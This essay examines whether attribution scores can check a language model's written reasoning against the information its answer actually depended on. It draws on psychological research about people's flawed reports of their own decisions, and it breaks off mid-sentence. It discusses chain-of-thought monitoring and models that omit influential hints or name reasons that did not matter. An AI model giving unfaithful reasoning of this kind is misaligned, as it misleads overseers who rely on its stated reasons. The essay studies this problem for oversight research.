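# Checking a language model's stated reasoning against traces of the information it used

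## The question, the terms and the argument

A large language model is a program that generates text, and many current models generate written reasoning before an answer. That reasoning often refers to the evidence the answer is supposedly based on. Researchers have separately built methods that estimate how strongly each part of a model's input affected each part of its output. Comparing the reasoning with these estimates might show whether the stated reasons match the information the answer depended on. Psychologists have made similar comparisons with people for decades, checking what people say about their decisions against records of the information they looked at.

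Take an invented case. A bank gives a model a loan application with four pieces of evidence:

- E1, the applicant's income
- E2, the applicant's repayment history
- E3, the applicant's postcode
- E4, a note in which a human reviewer recommends refusal

The model writes a paragraph about the income and some missed repayments, then declines the loan. The paragraph mentions neither the postcode nor the note. The text alone cannot show whether the model used the information it named, because it could have written the same paragraph if it had based its decision on the note and then given more acceptable reasons.

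### How a model produces its reasoning and its answer

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) explains to psychologists that the network computes an internal state for every position in each of several dozen layers, and that the state at one position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The model uses the final state at the last position to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

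In this process, called autoregressive generation, the reasoning a model has written becomes part of its input. If the reviewer's note (E4) makes the model more likely to write negative sentences about the repayment history, those sentences can make refusal more likely, even if the note has no other effect on the decision.

Researchers mostly work with the logarithm of a probability, the log probability. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn that product into a sum:

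$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_j \log P(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the passage, $y_j$ its $j$-th token and $y_{<j}$ the tokens before that one. Cognitive scientists often use the negative of this log probability, which they call surprisal. Suppose the model gives "decline" a probability of 0.90 with the note in the prompt and 0.45 without it. The log probabilities are about −0.11 and −0.80, so removing the note lowers the log probability by 0.69.

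An importance score is a number that estimates how much one piece of text affected one later piece. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) estimates such scores for every pair of an earlier and a later unit of text. The importance trajectory of E4 is the series of its scores from the first sentence of the reasoning to the verdict, and the loan case has four such trajectories. Scores can also be positive or negative. The method in *DeltaTrace* (2026) distinguishes tokens that supported a response from tokens that opposed it, which matters here because a decent income would count against refusal.

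### Why people rely on the reasoning

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. According to *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), models write it mainly because doing so improves their performance. It is also useful for oversight, because a person or another model can inspect the text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) covers 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. OpenAI wants a monitor to be able to predict several properties, including whether a model relied on a particular hint, and the reviewer's note is a hint of that kind.

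Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for overseeing a model by monitoring its chain of thought. The chain of thought has to exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, people have to be able to read it, it has to reflect the computation the model performed, the monitor has to catch harmful behaviour, and reading the reasoning has to improve on watching the model's actions alone. Comparing the chain of thought with importance trajectories bears on the third condition. Developers have a new reason to want such a check, because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports lower monitorability than in the preceding model and stresses the need for auditing techniques that go beyond examining the chain of thought.

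Lending also raises a concern about accountability. A US creditor that refuses an application must disclose its principal reasons, and official commentary from the CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The creditor need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the rule requires an accurate list of factors, which is close to what an importance trajectory might supply. If the note drove the refusal, a letter that copied the model's paragraph would seem to fail this requirement.

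### Present, mentioned, encoded, used

All four pieces of evidence are present in the prompt, and the reasoning mentions two of them. Information may also be encoded, meaning that a simple classifier (a probe) can recover it from the model's internal states. Being present, mentioned or encoded does not show that the answer depended on the information.

Laubrock's experiments show how large the gap can be between what a model encodes and what its answers depend on. In six open models and their post-trained versions (further trained to act as assistants), probes separated human-written German texts from AI-written ones well, but the models' own answers did not and often ranked the texts the wrong way round.

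Probes are also harder to interpret when the input contains the reasoning itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) fed a model's own analyses of software vulnerabilities back into it. Their probes could tell whether a given reasoning step was present, scoring between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But classifiers that saw only the text did about as well, so the probes may have detected only the wording. Intervening on the model's internal states was more informative. Suppressing the relevant direction changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This suggests that the verdict depended on that direction, though the evidence is not overwhelming (p = 0.051).

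Here, a model uses a piece of information if changing or removing it would change the output or the output's probability. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a test for information that points to a particular answer. If the model gives that answer, they withhold the information and draw four new answers. They count the information as influential if the original answer comes back at most once, and as non-influential if it comes back three or four times. If it comes back twice, they leave the case unscored. The test considers only behaviour, so if the loan model would have refused the loan because of the repayment history anyway, the note counts as non-influential, however much processing the network devoted to it.

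Asking a model which evidence deserves weight does not reveal whether its choices depend on that evidence either. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, then swapped the sources' track records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, yet the swap moved its choices by 0.0 percentage points. GPT-6 Sol identified the more reliable source every time, and its choices moved by 100 points.

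Stated reasoning is faithful if it matches what produced the answer. People easily mistake plausibility and correctness for faithfulness. The loan model's paragraph is plausible because a loan officer would find it sensible, and the refusal may be correct, if the applicant would have defaulted, but the paragraph could still misstate why the model refused the loan. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that a plausible rationale shows only that a system can generate rationales, because it could reach its output through one process and produce a persuasive explanation through another.

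Reasoning can be plausible and still be wrong. In one case from Li and colleagues, a model claimed that null characters embedded in a string would cause a buffer overflow. A jury of three language models unanimously accepted the analysis, but human experts found it technically wrong. A correct answer does not guarantee valid reasoning either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), which deals with grade-school mathematics, argues that if right answers frequently accompany invalid reasoning, the reasoning text is poor evidence of how the model reached its answer.

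Stated reasoning that names evidence can be unfaithful in two ways. One is omission, which means leaving out information that influenced the answer. The loan paragraph does this if the note mattered, and experiments have repeatedly found models doing it. The other is false attribution, which means naming information that had no influence. The loan paragraph does this if the income made no difference.

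### Which question about a decision

"Why did the model refuse?" combines several questions. Wang lists six things an explanation of a decision might target. The list concerns human decisions that language models try to explain, but it also applies to a model's own decisions.

| Target | Wang's examples | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Preference or parameter | Loss sensitivity, temporal discounting | How heavily does a possible default weigh against lost interest? |
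| Rule or strategy | Expected-value comparison, lexicographic choice | Does a missed repayment rule out approval whatever the income? |
| Information use | Attention to particular attributes or outcomes | Which of E1 to E4 did the refusal depend on? |
| Process | Search order, response time, evidence accumulation | When in the reasoning did refusal become likely? |
| Contextual cause | Framing, time pressure, social cues | Would different wording on the form have changed the verdict? |
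| Population structure | Latent decision types, subgroup differences | Do different models fall into distinct types of lender? |

An importance trajectory addresses information use, and perhaps part of the process row, because it covers the steps of the output. It would not reveal the model's decision rule, because a high score for E2 is equally consistent with a model that weighs repayment history against income and one that rejects anyone with a missed payment. The reviewer's note belongs in two rows because it is both a piece of information and a social cue. Wang allows one explanation to have several targets, provided the claim states how they are related.

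Wang also insists that the evidence fit the target. For a claim about attention, the evidence Wang suggests includes gaze, information search and the counterfactual masking of information. Gaze and search records are standard data in decision research, and masking is one of the standard ways to compute an importance score, so the list already includes methods for studying both people and machines. Wang also worries that when a model explains a person's choice, its account can be true to the model's own computation and still wrong about the person. This worry doesn't apply to the loan case, because the same system makes the decision and gives the reasons.

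### The argument for the method

The case for checking stated reasons against importance trajectories needs five premises.

1. There is a fact about which information the decision depended on.
2. An importance trajectory measures that dependence.
3. Neither the report nor the measurement alters the process in a way that spoils the comparison.
4. The reasoning text makes claims about evidence that are definite enough to score.
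5. A mismatch between those claims and the trajectory shows that the stated reasoning is inaccurate.

Therefore importance trajectories can check stated reasoning.

Autoregressive generation complicates the first premise. The note's direct effect is the difference it makes while the written reasoning stays fixed. Its total effect is the difference that removing it makes when the model reasons afresh. The note might have almost no direct effect and a large total one if it acted by shaping the written reasoning. So there may be two facts about dependence, and a trajectory that measures one can mislead anybody who wanted the other. This is a problem for premise 2 however accurate the scores are.

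Premise 3 concerns reactivity, the extent to which giving a report, or being measured, changes the process under study. A model that has to write out reasons might reach a different verdict from one that answers immediately. Premise 4 requires the text to be definite enough to score. "The missed repayments in March and April weigh against approval" meets this requirement, whereas "the overall profile raises concerns" might refer to anything in the file.

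Even with a sound measure and a definite text, premise 5 could fail, because the paragraph might describe what would justify a refusal while the trajectory tracks what raised the probability of the word "decline". The argument also works in only one direction. A match would not prove the reasoning faithful, since a model can name the right evidence and misdescribe how it affected the answer.

### Why decision research is the precedent

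Psychologists have had to deal with each of these premises when studying people. In process tracing, they record what happens between the presentation of a choice and the choice itself. One of their sources is the verbal report, which is what a person says about their thinking during or after the task. Nisbett and Wilson questioned such reports in 1977, arguing that people often lack access to the processes behind their own judgments. Ericsson and Simon replied to doubts of this kind by distinguishing the information involved in a person's thinking from the process that used it. People may be able to report the information without having access to the process. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies this distinction to language models. "I looked at the repayment history" is a claim about information, which is the easier kind to report, and a trajectory could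 test it.

Another research tradition, policy capturing, is even closer to the arithmetic of importance scores. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) describes the method. Researchers collect many judgments of cases that vary in their cues (pieces of information that could influence a decision), estimate how much weight each cue carried, and compare those estimates with the weights the judges report. People have real but partial insight into their own weights. According to the same review, a poor match can reflect missing insight, inconsistent judgment, or a difference between the cues the analyst measured and the attributes the judge had in mind. Two of these three explanations would defeat premise 5.

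The analogy with human judges is imperfect because a model is easier to study in one way and harder in another. Laubrock notes that researchers can only infer which cues human judges used from their judgments, whereas they can record, replace and restore every state of a network. They can run the same loan application again without the note, and the model will have no memory of the first attempt. However, the model receives the whole file at once instead of choosing which folders to open, so researchers have no search to record and must use the importance score instead.

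Cognitive scientists already borrow from process tracing when they study models, though for another purpose. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) discusses "process-trace linking", the hypothesis that properties of a model's intermediate text correspond to the dynamics of human processing. For instance, a longer chain of thought on a harder puzzle might parallel a person's longer response time. Shah and colleagues caution that a difference in length need not reflect a difference in the mechanism of interest, and that the text may follow stylistic conventions or misstate what drove the answer. Process-trace linking also relates the length and structure of a trace to human effort, rather than comparing the reasons in the trace with the information the model used.

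No study found so far applies the full process-tracing analogy, in which importance trajectories replace search records and stated evidence replaces verbal reports, but some are partly similar. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) splits a chain of thought into chunks and asks the model for its decision after each one. This tracks how the decision forms, but not the evidence behind it. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) is closer. It measured how ratings, prices and nudges affected the choices of AI shopping agents, then used a second model to count how often the agents' reasoning mentioned each attribute. The mentions matched the measured effects well, but the researchers trusted the effects more because the reasoning might not be faithful.

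## What people can and cannot report about their own decisions

A loan officer who refuses an application can usually give a sensible-sounding reason. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that such explanations may not come from any memory of how the decision came about. On their account, people work out what would plausibly cause a decision like that, then report it as if they had observed it. If the plausible cause is also the real one, the report is accurate, but because of a good theory rather than introspection.

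To test this, Nisbett and Wilson needed to know what had really influenced people. In most of their studies, they changed one feature of a situation for only some participants, so a difference between the groups showed that the feature mattered. They then asked the participants whether the feature had affected them.

### Omitted and invented reasons

In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said it had not.

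In another study, some of the 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. The researchers expected the pair to bring the brand Tide to mind. On average, the eight cues of this kind doubled the frequency of the target word, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers suggested that the pairs had influenced them, about a third agreed that they probably had, but these reports were a poor guide to the pairs' actual effect. For some target words nobody reported an influence, while for others more than twice as many people reported one as had probably been affected.

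These figures also show a weakness of the study. If 10% of people name Tide without the cue and 20% with it, about half of those who named it after learning the pair would have done so anyway. "My mother uses Tide" may have been a good explanation for them, but the experiment cannot identify them. Nisbett and Wilson concede more generally that the stimulus they manipulated may have been necessary for a response without being its most important cause.

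They also describe a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling too far apart to reach at once. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and the person typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Slightly less than a third of participants acknowledged the hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier also tried a decoy hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which did not help people solve the problem. Everyone who saw the decoy before the real hint credited the decoy and denied that the real hint had played any part.

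People can also say they were influenced by information that made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions omitted a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission had no detectable effect on how moving readers found the passage, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it increased the impact. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some may have given the answer they thought the experimenter wanted.

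These studies cannot tell us how often everyday explanations are wrong. Nisbett and Wilson chose the situations largely because they expected people to be mistaken about them. (They turned out to be bad at predicting which stimuli would matter, and in general did no better than their participants.)

### Why outside observers matter to the argument

To test whether people have access to their own thinking, Nisbett and Wilson compared participants' reports with those of observers who had only read a description of the situation. The accuracy of participants' reports could not settle the question alone, because people might have access that is unreliable, and someone with a good theory of human behaviour would be accurate without any. Observers have no memory of what went through a participant's head, so if participants describe the influences on them no better than observers do, their reports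 can be explained without private knowledge.

The main evidence comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee during her interview, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and then reported how each factor had affected each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how much a person's attractiveness would affect their liking for her.

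| Judgment | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' predictions | Correlation of participants' reports with measured effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were very accurate about what had affected their judgments of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose predictions correlated 0.98 with the measured effects. This result alone is ambiguous, because participants could have remembered what the observers inferred. The other three rows are more informative. Participants were wrong about what had affected their liking for the applicant, and their errors were similar to those of people who had never read about her. That would be hard to explain if participants were relying on memory.

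Nisbett and Wilson concluded that psychologists should stop treating a correct report as proof of awareness. A report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than what an observer could say from a general description of the situation. This standard would also apply to any system that explains itself, including the loan model.

The experiment is less secure than the standard. Each correlation in the table rests on five points, one for each factor, and each point is an average over many people, which can hide individuals who knew quite well what had influenced them. Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data and found evidence that participants had access to their own processes. They thought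 researchers should ask when people have this access instead of whether they have it.

### Ericsson and Simon's account of a valid report

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that psychologists need a theory of how people produce reports, just as a physicist who weighs things needs a theory of the balance. In their theory, whatever a person attends to enters short-term memory, which holds only a few items, perhaps four, with new items displacing old ones. Some of these items pass into long-term memory, which is more durable but slower and less reliable to search. A report of a thought process has to draw on one of these two stores, so people cannot report from memory information they never attended to.

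Mental arithmetic shows what this predicts. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 might work out that 7 times 45 is 315, then add 450 to get 765. They can report the 315 because it passed through short-term memory, but not how they knew that 3 plus 4 makes 7, because they retrieved that sum from long-term memory without any intermediate steps. As a skill becomes automatic with practice, its intermediate steps stop passing through short-term memory, so an expert may have less to report than a novice. For example, a loan officer with thirty years' experience might recognise a bad file at a glance but struggle to list what was bad about it.

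Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation. At the first, people speak thoughts that are already in words. At the second, they put images or other non-verbal thoughts into words. At the third, they have to select, infer or explain, which means producing information that the task itself did not require. Thinking aloud belongs to the first two levels, and giving reasons usually belongs to the third. The difference matters for validity, because an explanation may contain inferences that the person made only when somebody asked for it. (It also matters for reactivity, since Ericsson and Simon expected explaining to alter the thinking itself.)

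The timing of a report also affects its validity. People giving a concurrent report can draw directly on short-term memory, and those giving a retrospective report immediately after the task may still be able to. After a delay or many similar trials, they have to search long-term memory and may retrieve the wrong episode. A report should therefore be valid if it concerns information the person attended to on a particular occasion and they give it during the task or straight after.

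A question about how someone reached a decision should not suggest its answer. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether someone solved a puzzle by first aiming for an intermediate goal, X. Asking "Did you use X as a subgoal?" can lead anyone who finds the idea plausible to say yes. The evidence is stronger if the person spontaneously says "I was first trying to get X", even though the two answers have the same content.

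Under favourable conditions, reports and behaviour agree closely. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment by Dulany and O'Connell in which people stated a rule before sorting each card. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would. However, the task was simple, and people were deliberately trying to work out the rule. The experiment shows that people can report a rule they are deliberately applying, but it has little bearing on influences like the position of a pair of stockings.

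Even valid reports can be incomplete. People under heavy mental load tend to fall silent, and some thoughts pass too quickly to be spoken. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded people talking through arithmetic puzzles and used software to prompt them whenever they went quiet. The researchers still had to discard 1,240 of 6,400 recordings because these contained nothing relevant to the task. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's warning that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". If the loan officer mentions the repayment history while reading the file, that is good evidence that they attended to it, but they may also have taken the postcode into account without mentioning it.

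### How far the two papers conflict

The two papers have a reputation for taking opposite positions. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* treats their dispute as typical of polarised views on introspection, and the rhetoric in both papers encourages this reading. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people's reports of what influenced them may have little value except to researchers who study explanations. Ericsson and Simon call verbal reports "thoroughly reliable" when researchers elicit them with care.

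Nisbett and Wilson nearly agree with Ericsson and Simon, however, about what people can report. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they feel, how they evaluate things and what they plan, and that they can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon point out that this is exactly what short-term memory should contain. Both pairs of researchers also hold that people who lack the relevant memory will fill the gap with inference.

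Ericsson and Simon object mainly to the questions participants were asked. In one of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson review, the interviewer told participants that they had taken more electric shock than average and asked, "Why do you suppose you did?" Participants could not answer from memory because they had never thought about the average, and the wording encouraged them to theorize. The same problem affects any experiment that compares separate groups, because a person who saw one version of a file has no memory of reacting differently to another. It also affects studies that ask readers how they would have felt about a story without one of its paragraphs.

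The papers disagree on timing. Nisbett and Wilson say that researchers usually asked their questions immediately, often within seconds. Ericsson and Simon think that in most of the studies the delay was long enough for the relevant information to have left short-term memory. Both could be right, since a few seconds of other mental work can clear short-term memory. But forgetting does not explain the word-pair study, where students remembered the pairs but did not know that "ocean-moon" had made them think of Tide. According to Ericsson and Simon's theory, this link would never have entered short-term memory, so the students could not have reported it whatever they were asked.

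Maier's cord experiment is more open to dispute. Ericsson and Simon note that the people who failed to mention the hint were those who described the solution as arriving in one step rather than several. This fits the idea that people report what passes through short-term memory and miss what triggers a sudden recognition. That idea does not explain why people who saw the decoy first were so sure it had helped.

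Both papers leave us with a distinction between two kinds of claim. "I read the repayment history and noticed two missed payments" describes what somebody attended to, and a report of this made soon afterward deserves some trust. "I refused because of the missed payments" is a causal claim, which implies that the decision would have been different, or at least less likely, without them. People do not observe this by attending to their thoughts. A statement that gives evidence as the reason for a decision is always partly a causal claim.

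### Reasons for choices that people did not make

In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to separate people's reasons from their decisions, which *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes. Participants chose the more attractive face from each pair of photographs of women, then received the photograph and explained their choice. In 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the face they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment ended. The researchers called this choice blindness.

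Many participants justified a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the swapped face had, which could not have been their reason for choosing the original face. Others mentioned features that were missing from the picture in their hands, so they may have partly remembered their original choice. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, researchers compared the reasons for real and swapped choices on markers such as certainty, specificity and emotionality, and found no significant differences.

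That null result is the most important finding for anyone who has to judge an explanation by its wording. A confident, detailed reason for a real choice looks much like one for a choice the person never made. This doesn't mean that people also invented their reasons for real choices. They may answer from memory when the photograph in their hand matches that memory and construct an answer when it doesn't.

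Other researchers have since replicated the effect with consumer products, moral decisions and reports of symptoms. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* argues that poor memory alone does not produce it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people notice some of the swaps without saying so. If so, the 13% who spoke up at once are a minimum estimate of how many noticed.

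### What a fair test requires

If people can notice something without mentioning it, a study that relies on what they mention will underestimate their awareness. To address this problem, Newell and Shanks proposed four criteria for measuring awareness in a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences on decisions. The measure should be reliable, meaning unaffected by factors with no bearing on the behaviour, and relevant, covering only information that bears on the decision. It should also be immediate, and it should be sensitive, giving people the best chance of retrieving what they know, for instance by showing them the same cues they had when they decided.

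The stockings study looks weaker when judged by the standard of relevance. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggest that shoppers may have worked from left to right and held off from choosing the early pairs. A shopper might have followed the rule of taking the latest pair unless an earlier one was better. She would then have compared the pairs for quality, and position would have mattered only because it determined which pair she saw last. She could reasonably tell an interviewer that position hadn't influenced her. She would still be wrong to claim that the last pair had a finer weave, since the pairs were identical, but her account of how she decided would be much better than the study implies.

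A fair test therefore needs questions about the information people actually weighed and an independent measure of how much each piece affected their decisions.

### Stated weights and recovered weights

Policy capturing provides such a measure. If a loan officer has rated a hundred applications, the researcher can recover the weights by fitting an equation to the ratings:

$$J_i = b_0 + b_1 c_{i1} + b_2 c_{i2} + \dots + b_k c_{ik} + e_i$$

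Here $J_i$ is the rating of application $i$, $c_{i1}$ is the value of its first cue, $b_1$ is the weight of that cue, and $e_i$ is the part of the rating that the cues don't explain. Regression finds the weights that make the unexplained part as small as possible overall. We can then compare these fitted weights with the ones the officer states.

Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in 1971, most of which used clinical psychologists or stockbrokers. Nisbett and Wilson report that the review concluded that self-insight was poor and that every relevant study had found serious discrepancies between stated and fitted weights. But they were struck that almost all the studies also found at least some correspondence, which made them nearly the only evidence of accurate reporting the two could find. They suggested that clinicians and stockbrokers learn explicit rules about which information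 should count, and may have just been reciting those rules. To test this, they proposed asking for the weights before the person sees any cases, or asking what weights the average stockbroker uses. If those answers predict the fitted weights as well as the person's own report does, the report adds no information.

Low agreement can also mislead, because it may reflect how researchers ask. Reilly and Doherty reported in 1989 that many judges could pick out their own policy from among other people's, which suggests that people may recognise weights they cannot easily put into numbers.

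The equation may also be wrong. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier work for assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. Many people take shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute. If a loan officer rejects anyone with a missed payment, and people with missed payments also tend to have low incomes, a weighted sum may suggest that income influenced the decisions when it didn't. An officer who correctly reports ignoring income would then seem mistaken.

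Morris and colleagues let the model of decision-making vary from person to person. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of options that differed on nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent. In a third they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Afterwards they rated how much weight they had placed on each attribute and whether they had used each of three shortcuts. The researchers fitted several models to each person's choices and used the best-fitting one as the standard for judging that person's reports. A full weighted sum of the attributes was the best fit for only 40% of participants.

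People knew well how much weight they gave each attribute. For each person, the researchers correlated the nine stated weights with the nine fitted ones. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the housing studies used only one attribute, which makes a high correlation easy to get, but the averages without such participants were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about their shortcuts, with between 35% and 47% identifying their whole method correctly, against 17% by chance. This pattern fits the older distinction between information and process, since people were better at reporting which attributes mattered than how they had combined them.

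The study also included Nisbett and Wilson's comparison between deciders and observers. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for accurately describing that person's decision process. These observers knew much more than those in the Nisbett and Bellows experiment, who had only a general description, but they still did worse than the deciders. Their correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the deciders. By the standard Nisbett and Wilson proposed in 1977, the deciders' greater accuracy counts as awareness.

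Accurate reports may not come from awareness of the decision process, though. Somebody who has always hated traffic noise can report giving it a large weight without remembering any of the hundred choices. Morris and colleagues considered whether deciders had private theories about themselves, and found that observers who were demographically similar to a decider were no more accurate. But people of the same age, race and gender can have very different tastes in housing. Nisbett and Wilson's first control, asking people for the weights before they make any choices, would more directly separate knowledge of their preferences from knowledge of how they just decided.

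The conditions also favoured accurate reports. The attributes were on the screen, all of them were plausible reasons for liking a home or a film, and the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people report accurately when the real influences are noticeable and plausible, so the high correlations do not contradict their account, but the participants' advantage over observers does. The study did not ask about influences that people would not think of as reasons, such as left-to-right position.

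A single person's report is hard to judge, because accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance and none of the individual traits the researchers measured predicted it, including people's own ratings of their insight into themselves. Experts were too pessimistic about accuracy overall. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 people working in decision science to predict the average correlation for homes, the mean guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

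### Predicting choices from what people say

Thinking aloud became less popular as a research method partly because transcripts take so long to analyse, but language models can now speed this up. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated that hand-coding their 4,947 usable transcripts would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them in less than two hours for $74, though it agreed with the human coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other.

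The largest of the new studies, Xie, Xiong and Wilson's *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* (2025), pairs 44,038 transcripts with the risky choices people made while speaking. Language models that analysed the transcripts predicted the choices better than classic cognitive models and neural networks did. The researchers conclude that verbal reports contain information that behaviour alone does not provide.

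This is evidence that the transcripts are informative, but it is weaker evidence that they are valid, because a report can predict a choice without naming what caused it. For a report to be valid, the choice must change, or become less likely, if the information named in the report is different. In the stockings example, if every shopper who picks the rightmost pair says that its weave is finer, her explanation predicts her choice perfectly but is still false. It would predict her choice just as well if she cited sheerness instead, as long as she attributed it to the pair she picked.

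What people say while deciding may match what they choose for several reasons. They may decide early and spend the rest of the recording justifying the choice. They may announce the answer ("I'll take the safe one") before pressing the button. Or a feeling they never mention may influence both the choice and the reasons they give. A concurrent report is less prone to forgetting than a retrospective one, but it doesn't rule out any of these possibilities.

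A stricter test is whether reports from some decisions help to predict others. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a language model write small programs to explain how each of 72 people chose between gambles, using either their choices alone or their choices and transcripts of them thinking aloud. They scored the programs on ten choices that the language model had not seen, so a program could not succeed by repeating a choice the person had announced. Adding the transcripts improved the fit on average, and for 59.7% of the participants.

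Using transcripts as well as choices improved the fit and changed the type of program that fitted best for 69.4% of participants, most often from one that compares the options directly to one that first works out a value for each. Different processes can produce the same choices, so a transcript might help to decide between them. The better fit gives some support to this, but the change of type does not show that the new type is correct. Some of the changes could be noise, because two searches using the same choices might also end with different types of program.

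In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* (2026), 86 people made 20 choices between gambles and wrote a few lines after each about how and why they chose. Language models then identified the reasons in the texts. Profiles of the reasons for each problem predicted new choices about as well as established models did. But the reasons depended more on the structure of the problem than on the person. We would expect this if people accurately reported a shared way of deciding, but also if they applied a shared theory of what makes a gamble attractive. Outside observers who explained the same gambles without choosing between them might give much the same reasons. To distinguish the two possibilities, a researcher could change the payoff or probability that a person cites and see whether that person's choice changes.

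## What records of information search reveal about human decisions

A transcript of someone thinking aloud contains only what they manage to say. Psychologists can also record which information a person looks at before deciding, and this record doesn't depend on the person's ability to describe their own thinking.

### How researchers record search

The simplest method uses an information board. A researcher puts cards in envelopes and arranges them in a grid, with a row for each option and a column for each attribute. A loan officer might see three rows of applicants, with columns for income, repayment history and postcode. The officer opens envelopes until ready to choose, and the researcher records which ones and in what order. *The role of process data in the development and testing* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard, 2011) credits John Payne with pioneering this technique in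 1976.

Mouselab puts the board on a computer screen. In an early Mouselab study, *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986), Payne, Bettman and Johnson showed students a grid of closed boxes. The top row held the probabilities of four outcomes, and each of the next four rows held one gamble's payoffs. A box opened when the pointer entered it and closed when the pointer left, so only one value was visible at a time. The program recorded the order in which people opened boxes and how long each stayed open, to a sixtieth of a second. Payne and colleagues calculated that people could move between boxes in under a tenth of a second, so the pace should mainly reflect how long they took to decide where to look next. However, having to open boxes can itself make people search more systematically.

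Eye-tracking leaves all the information visible. A camera follows the reflection of light from the cornea, often more than a thousand times a second, and software separates fixations, when the gaze rests on one spot, from the rapid jumps between them. The record is more detailed, but researchers have to assume that people process whatever their eyes rest on. Psychologists were still examining this assumption when *Process-tracing methods in decision making* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) surveyed the field.

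Mouselab and eye-tracking both record the sequence of cells a person viewed and the time spent on each, such as applicant A's income for 0.6 seconds, then A's repayment history for 0.9 seconds. Researchers can use this record to calculate how much information the person acquired, how long they spent on each item, and how evenly they divided their time.

### The search index

The order of search has received the most attention from researchers, according to Perkovic, Bown and Kaptan (2018), mainly because of a simple measure in Payne's 1976 paper. The measure compares two kinds of move. In an alternative-based transition, a person stays with one option and looks at a different attribute, such as going from applicant A's income to A's repayment history. In an attribute-based transition, they stay with one attribute and look at a different option, such as going from A's income to B's income.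 The index is the difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

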